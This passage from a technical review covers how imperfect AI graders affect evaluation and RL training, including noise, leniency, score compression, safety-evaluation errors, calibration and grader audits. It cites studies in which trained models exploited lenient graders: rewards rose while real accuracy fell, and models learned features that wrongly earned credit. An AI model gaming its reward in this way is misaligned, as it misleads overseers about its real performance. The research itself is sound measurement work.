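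These runs used RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a wider spread of scores acts like a higher learning rate. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), the average shift in answer length under the three reward models with the widest spread fell from 134 to 68 tokens once all the reward models had the same spread, although a change in the comparison model explains part of the drop. Some of the harm in Razin and colleagues' main experiment might therefore disappear with a higher learning rate or with GRPO. Scores made equal by rounding would still carry no signal under either method.

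### Random errors in the reward

Suppose that a valid answer earns a reward of 1 with probability TPR and an invalid one with probability FPR, and that errors are otherwise random. The expected rewards are then TPR and FPR, and the gap between them is J. Under GRPO, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the gap in average advantage is

J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of answers that the grader approves. The denominator is the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward.

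If half the answers are valid, the gap is 2.0 for a perfect grader, 1.41 for the sound one and 0.60 for the lenient one, so a model learns from the lenient grader at about 30% of the speed it would from a perfect one. If 10% are valid, that falls to about 15%. Rad and colleagues predict that learning continues as long as J is positive, drifts when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. They tested this by deliberately corrupting the test results used to train a Qwen2.5 3B model to write Python, and accuracy started to fall when J dropped below zero.

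In their theory, random errors delay learning but don't change the final result. But training budgets are finite, and at a J of 0.3 the model reached 16.0% when most of the errors were wrong rejections and 14.6% when most were wrong approvals, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Leniency may thus harm training slightly more than strictness at the same J.

Moderate grading noise was nearly harmless in some experiments. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. Reversing up to 20% of groups left the score on 90 other problems within one point of the 0.89 reached without noise. The 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about two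 points, and reversing 40% lowered it substantially.

Reversing the results of a whole group is an unusually mild kind of noise. It reverses all the group's advantages, so if it happens 20% of the time, the average advantage keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Plesner and colleagues also reversed the results of individual answers or tests at a rate of 10%, which disturbs the ranking within a group. The best scores fell by about four points, though there were only two runs for each kind of noise. Real leniency is more like this noise in individual results, because it affects particular answers rather than whole groups.

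Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI graders that predicted whether each program would pass. Both graders had a sensitivity above 90%, but the smaller one's approvals were correct less often.

| Source of reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Actual tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Grader with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Grader with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

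With the smaller grader, rewards kept rising while real performance fell, so someone watching only the rewards would have seen steady progress. This is the most direct evidence here that a grader that often gives wrong approvals can spoil training. However, each AI grader was used in only one run, and the graders may have differed in other ways.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than its error rate. If a grader wrongly approves answers with a feature the model can easily produce, training will favour that feature. In one controlled experiment they cite, the reward system accepted wrong arithmetic answers that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a weak grader scored medical answers against a rubric during training. The share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not really meet rose from 39% to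 65% as training went on. It did not rise with a strong grader.

Lenient tests can also be harmless if the model can't learn to benefit from their gaps. In a study of programming tests that let some wrong programs through, the training reward rose by 8.4 points but accuracy on other problems changed by only 0.2. A grader's overall accuracy is only a rough guide to whether it will harm training. In one comparison in the survey, training with graders that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

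Most of this evidence comes from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few trained models had more than 32 billion parameters. Other models can be less tolerant of incorrect rewards. Qwen2.5 7B scored 72% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 76% without noise, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they were reversed for 30%.

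### Safety evaluations

In a safety evaluation, a lenient grader passes responses it should flag. This shrinks the measured gap between two models' violation rates, as it does with pass rates. If the grader catches 25% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of acceptable responses, true violation rates of 2% and 10% appear as 4.4% and 6.1%. With 500 responses from each model, that gap is 1.2 standard errors, compared with 5.4 for a perfect grader, so the evaluation would probably show no clear difference.

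Small evaluations can miss a problem entirely. If 3% of a model's responses are violations and a grader catches a quarter of them with no false alarms, the grader has a 47% chance of flagging nothing in a test of 100 responses, compared with 5% for a perfect grader. If one model's violations are subtler than another's, unequal error rates can reverse the models' ranking, as they did in Fiedler's biology test.

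These safety figures are hypothetical, and published comparisons with human labels don't show that safety graders usually understate violations. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) had two experts label 270 responses and found that its grader missed subtle harms. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that process speech and other audio, found the opposite error across 500 responses, with its grader flagging safe answers that merely mentioned dangerous topics. The table also includes the two safety graders from the earlier example by Collot and colleagues at Meta.

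| Grader checked | Responses | Violations according to the gold labels | Flagged by the grader | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | about 195 | about 179 | 26 | 10 |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 186 | 226 | 3 | 43 |
| Collot and colleagues, first grader | 1,000 | 83 | 196 | 20 | 133 |
| Collot and colleagues, second grader | 1,000 | 83 | 116 | 36 | 69 |

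Only the grader in the first row understated the number of violations, mainly because violations were so common in that sample. It missed about 13% of the violations and wrongly flagged about 13% of the acceptable responses. The paper gives lower error rates, 9.6% and 3.7%, because it divides both counts by all 270 responses. It also calls its reported violation rates lower bounds, but with these error rates that is true only when more than half of the responses are violations. If 10% of responses were violations, the grader would report about 21%.

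Meta's second grader, by contrast, overstated the number of violations even though it missed 43% of them, because its false alarms outnumbered its misses by almost two to one. A grader can therefore seem cautious from its overall violation rate and still miss many violations, and anyone who uses it to find and remove harmful responses would let those through.

Safety graders generally agree well with people on standard test sets, but they can be much less accurate on responses to prompts designed to make models misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked graders on 6,442 human-labelled responses to such prompts. On average, the graders were only slightly better than a coin flip, and they substantially overstated how often the prompts had worked.

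### Release thresholds

The same release threshold corresponds to a different share of valid outputs under each grader. Suppose a developer releases a model only if at least 90% of its outputs pass. The lenient grader's measured pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21x, where x is the share of valid outputs, so a model with 72% valid outputs would qualify. The sound grader's is 0.20 + 0.70x, which reaches 90% only if every output is valid. A developer who set the threshold with the lenient grader and then switched to the sound one would block almost every model, and the opposite switch would release many that should have failed. Updating a grader can have the same effect, since Sunkavalli found large changes in severity between versions of the same model.

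Collot and colleagues write that measured violation rates feed directly into release decisions, which is a good reason to take these errors seriously. But their examples are about choosing between graders, and none shows a faulty grader changing a release decision.

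## Can a compressed grader be repaired, and when should it be dropped?

Subtracting a constant can undo uniform leniency, and stretching the scale can undo compression, but no formula can separate outputs that have the same score. If a grader gives every output the same score, the developer has to get scores that differ between outputs from the model, or drop the grader.

Stretching scores enlarges noise along with the differences in quality. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of one point, a grader's score rises by 0.25 points for each point of quality, and noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Multiplying each score's distance from the mean by four restores the slope to 1 but raises the noise to 1.2 points. Giving every output the average score would produce a smaller typical error, 1.0 points. A regression on gold labels would multiply by only about 1.6, which gives a typical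 error of about 0.8 points. The full stretch is better for comparing the averages of large groups, where noise cancels out, and the regression is better for individual outputs. Both leave the outputs in the same order.

Tests on real graders show the same limit. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of recalibrating scores. Fourteen significantly reduced the error, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.49 both before and after. Landesberg tried isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting rule under which the corrected score never falls as the raw score rises. Across five graders, it raised the overall correlation with the reference scores by about 23% but made almost no difference to picking the best answer to a prompt. Adding answer length to the correction broke ties and improved selection slightly, but also put more pairs in the wrong order.

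Correcting severity can also create a ceiling. The panel in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* was stricter than the experts, and isotonic regression removed the average difference by raising its scores. The maximum was still 5, so the corrected scores covered a narrower range.

A model that gives nearly every output the same score may still tell good outputs from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had two versions of Mistral Small score 300 machine-learning research proposals. The newer version gave 93% of them the same score, yet wrote a specific justification for each. When asked only to list defects, it separated 12 flawed proposals from 12 sound ones by defect count better than the older version did. Rewording the scoring prompt raised the standard deviation of its scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the older version's. On code reviews,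 the newer version could tell good work from bad. A developer should therefore judge a model together with its prompt and task, and try another format before dropping it.

### Reading the probabilities behind a score

Before a language model prints a score, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). A grader that gives 60% to a 4 and 40% to a 5 usually prints a 4, and so does one that gives them 95% and 5%. Weighting the scores by their probabilities gives 4.4 and 4.05, which keeps the difference.

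*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* measured how much information printed scores lose to ties. The table compares two of its graders' orderings of response pairs with GPT-4's preferences.

| Grader and scale | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
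| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

The wider scale reduced ties for both graders, but only Llama's new distinctions were mostly right. InternLM's were wrong as often as right, so the wider scale did not improve its grading.

The study then tried three alternatives to the printed score: the probability-weighted score, the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether a response was good, and a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of paired responses, with ties in the printed scores broken at random.

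| Grader | Printed score, 1 to 10 | Probability-weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | not tested |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66% | 0% | 7% | 73% |

Weighting improved three graders by four to six points but made Qwen3 much worse. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, failed because it didn't follow the prompts these methods need. Probes worked for all three models the researchers tried them on, but they require training pairs and access to the model's internals.

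Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most likely score with the probability-weighted mean. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, with scores from 1 to 9 and no written reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

Ties explain nearly all of this gain. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean ordered 72% of those correctly, compared with 50% for a coin flip, which adds about 3.7 points. For Llama, the figures were 35% and 69%, which adds about 6.7 points. Asking for scores from 1 to 99 did not fix the ties, which rose to 20% for GPT-4o.

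Wang and colleagues also found that asking for an explanation before the score concentrated the probabilities much more on one number. Llama's accuracy using the mean was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without one. The models tested are older and mostly small, and the result may not hold for current models that reason at length before answering.

Reading scores from token probabilities also has practical problems. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the grader produced scores from 0 to 100 one digit at a time, so reading only the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8. Some services reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, which can leave out possible scores. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) gave any missing score a tiny fixed probability.

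If a service doesn't return probabilities, the developer can average repeated runs. In a test on 500 prompts, Landesberg found that averaging five runs reduced ties for the top score from 99% of prompts to 29%. Accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking a tie usually didn't lead to a better choice. Repeating only the close cases achieved 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 grading calls per prompt instead of 20.

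For pass-or-fail graders, the probability of "yes" lets the developer choose the cut-off. A lenient grader might approve every output above 50%, and raising the cut-off to 90% would reject more bad outputs. In the signal-detection example, moving the cut-off nearly doubled the selective grader's J.

### Why more questions can't replace more graders

Even a grader that uses the whole scale may favour particular AI systems, and adding questions to a benchmark doesn't average out this bias. Generalizability theory, a method from educational measurement, explains why by dividing the variance of scores into components and predicting how reliable the results would be with different numbers of questions, graders or runs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the method, separates components that shift all scores without changing the ranking, such as grader severity, from those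 that change it.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, applied this to 350,000 judgments. Nine graders scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5, three times each. The questions came from three public benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand had selected because systems scored very differently on it. The error variance of a system's average score is

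error variance = V_SQ/q + V_SG/g + V_SQG/(q·g) + V_run/(q·g·r)

Here q, g and r are the numbers of questions, graders and runs. V_SQ measures how much the differences between systems depend on the question, V_SG how much they depend on the grader, and V_SQG how much they depend on the combination. V_run is the variation between runs. If V_S is the variance of true differences between systems,

reliability = V_S / (V_S + error variance)

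The V_SG term is divided only by the number of graders. With one grader and unlimited questions, every other error term disappears, and reliability reaches its limit of V_S / (V_S + V_SG). On MT-Bench, V_S was 0.044 and V_SG was about 0.029, which gives a limit of 0.60.

The limit depends on which graders are in the pool. Anand's nine graders included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one and a duplicate of another grader served through a different provider. The table also gives results for the other six, all current models. "Graders needed" means the number required for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions and three runs.

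| Questions | Limit with one grader, pool of nine | Graders needed | Limit with one grader, pool of six | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected set | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

Anand sensibly treats the result from the six graders as the main one, since nobody would choose a deliberately weak grader. Dropping the other three raised MT-Bench's limit by a third, an increase that adding questions could not have produced.

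Anand recommends adding graders before adding questions, but the figure of 25 graders is partly a result of using only 30 questions. The study's variance estimates suggest that about four graders would be enough with 100 questions. The best use of 360 grading calls on MT-Bench was 60 questions, six graders and one run, and a single run was best at every budget.

With one grader from the pool of nine and MT-Bench's usual 80 questions, the smallest difference distinguishable from noise was 0.54 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Anand found 17 papers that claimed improvements on MT-Bench. The median claimed improvement was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below 0.54.

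A highly reliable ranking can still be wrong. On a set of news summaries, going from one grader and 10 articles to nine graders and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

### Changing the question instead of the grader

The grading prompt can matter more than the size of the panel. Anand repeated the MT-Bench test with the benchmark's own prompt template, 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems, questions and graders, the limit for one grader rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3. All three changed at once, so the test doesn't show which one helped.

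A missing reference answer is a likely cause of compressed scores. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), graders without a reference answer gave correct answers an average of 3.91 out of 5 and wrong ones 2.32. With a reference answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, roughly doubling the gap. Where a trustworthy reference answer exists, supplying it is probably the first change to try.

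Anand also tested pairwise scoring by having four graders compare 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 questions. The limit for one grader was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. Anand compares this with pointwise limits of 0.600 to 0.798, but two of the limits for current graders were above 0.9, so the gain from the format itself is uncertain. The systems also differed greatly, with win rates from 10% to 87%. The same variance estimates imply that one grader could not reliably detect a gap smaller than about nine percentage points, even with unlimited questions.

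Pairwise scoring adds another bias, because the order of the answers affects the verdict. A system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first than when it came second. That is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points. The effect varied by system, reaching 25 points for one, so it doesn't cancel out when systems are compared. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of forced choices, depending on the grader. The developer should run both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties.

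Pairwise scoring works best when pointwise scores miss real differences between answers. On 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had scored as ties but that differed in the reference labels, Landesberg found that direct comparison gave a preference 98% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. But in a small test of choosing the best of four answers, pointwise scores achieved 80% of the possible improvement, while a full set of pairwise comparisons achieved 69% at twice the cost. The format therefore needs testing on the decision it will be used for.

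Forcing a grader to choose can also produce a preference between answers that don't meaningfully differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that graders often changed their preference between runs when two answers had nearly equal scores. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a speech grader gave louder recordings the same pointwise scores as the originals but preferred them in 59% of pairwise comparisons, so removing the ceiling on scores exposed a bias toward loudness. Pairwise scoring also can't show whether either output is acceptable.

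When the task needs an absolute verdict, adding a middle grade is a smaller change. Cole (2026) points out in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* that pass-or-fail verdicts can't reveal compression, because moving every underlying score towards the cut-off changes no verdict. Cole recommends at least three grades, such as "not met", "partly met" and "fully met".

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that graders favour scores in particular positions in the rubric. For most models, averaging over a few random orders of the scores was enough to reduce the resulting error.

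### An order of work for a panel

The checks that need the fewest resources should come first, because an early failure can make the later checks unnecessary. No study has tested the whole sequence below, but each step resolves a question that the previous one leaves open.

1. Look at the raw scores. Count ties, the categories each grader uses and the share of scores in its most common category, and check for missing replies. If there are repeated runs, make sure they are real. In Anand's study, the service at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of repeats, which would have made any grader look perfectly consistent.
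2. Add five to ten outputs with known faults. If a grader approves all of them, change its prompt or format now, since a change would make any later measurement of its error rates obsolete.
3. Have all the graders score the same outputs and fit a rater model to find differences in severity and poor fit. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot with many candidate graders, repeating the analysis with each one left out. It treats the results as a diagnosis, not as an automatic rule for choosing graders.
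4. Collect a larger calibration set, with enough invalid outputs to estimate specificity. This is the first step that can show whether an unusual grader is wrong or the rest of the panel is.
5. Choose a remedy, then test it on gold labels that played no part in the choice.

The remedy depends on the fault.

| Finding | Remedy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores too high by a steady amount | Subtract the offset | The order is intact, and a few anchors are enough |
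| Narrow scores, mostly in the right order | Use probabilities or repeated runs, then rescale if the pass mark requires it | Rescaling printed scores can't separate ties |
| Many ties at the top | Add a reference answer or compare outputs directly | The scores no longer contain the difference |
| Reliable on some kinds of output only | Use the grader only for those | One correction can't fit both kinds |
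| Rejections much more informative than approvals | Use it to flag outputs for review | Its approvals add little, but its rejections find faults |
| No useful information in any format | Remove it | Its verdicts only shift the panel's result |

Reweighting comes after these remedies because it needs the most labels and can't break ties or remove shared errors. Choosing graders separately for each output, as Li and colleagues did, doesn't always transfer to new data. On two sets of summaries not used in training, this method's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.70 on the first, compared with 0.64 for a fixed panel, and 0.63 on the second, compared with 0.68. Equal weights are a sensible default for the graders that remain.

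### When rare rejections are worth keeping

A grader that approves nearly everything may still be useful for finding faults. In the example with 3,700 valid and 300 invalid outputs, a person checking the lenient grader's 223 rejections would find 75 invalid outputs, compared with about 17 in a random sample of the same size. Automatically rejecting all 223 would have the same drawback as a minority veto, because it would discard 148 valid outputs.

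A lenient grader helps a panel by catching faults that the other graders miss. Suppose the sound grader from the voting examples checks the outputs first and approves 3,390, of which 60 are invalid. If the two graders' errors are independent, the lenient grader rejects 148 of the approved outputs and is right about 15 of them. About 10% of its rejections are therefore correct, compared with 1.8% for random checks, so they are worth reviewing if catching one fault justifies about ten reviews. If both graders tend to catch the same faults, the lenient one will find fewer new ones.

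A low J alone is a poor reason to remove a grader. A grader that rejects 5% of invalid outputs and never rejects a valid one has a J of only 0.05, yet every rejection is correct and needs no review. The case for removal is strong when J is near zero and the rejections are no more accurate than random checks. For example, a grader that approves 95% of 72 valid outputs and 95% of 72 invalid ones has an estimated J of zero, and the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.07. With only ten outputs of each kind, the interval would be too wide to justify removing the grader.

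A developer should also remove a grader if the panel does better without it on fresh gold labels, even if the grader has some value alone. Disagreement with the majority isn't enough reason to remove a grader, because the one strict grader on a lenient panel may be right. If a panel averages scores, removing a lenient grader will lower the averages even though the outputs are the same, so the developer needs to reset the pass mark.

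### After a model update

A new model version is a new grader, even if the name barely changes. The developer needs to repeat the raw-score checks and the test with known-bad outputs, then re-estimate offsets, error rates, pass marks and any panel weights. They can reuse the gold labels, but will need new ones if the models being graded have also changed.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of sound, flawed and ordinary outputs. It asks three questions in order:

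- Do more than half the scores have the same value, or do sound and flawed outputs differ by less than 0.3 standard deviations? If so, don't use the new version.
- Do the two versions agree less on the order of outputs than each does with itself on a second run? If so, rescore the old outputs or keep the old version.
- Do more than 10% of outputs move across the pass mark? If so, recalibrate.

They set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, so the exact numbers are provisional. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the audit recommended recalibration. On a larger set of proposals, 33% crossed the pass mark, and recalibration reduced that to 19%.

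Recalibration can't restore the old ranking. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Removing compression from Gemma 3's scores would produce the same pattern, but a straight-line correction explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Gemma 4 separated sound from flawed proposals much better, so its ranking may well have been the better one. In that case, the developer should adopt the new version and rescore the old outputs before comparing them with new ones.

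The fixed audit set can exaggerate a change. Gemma's average shift was 0.30 standard deviations on that set but only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, so a result close to a threshold needs checking on a larger sample of everyday outputs. A new prompt or scale needs the same checks as a new model.
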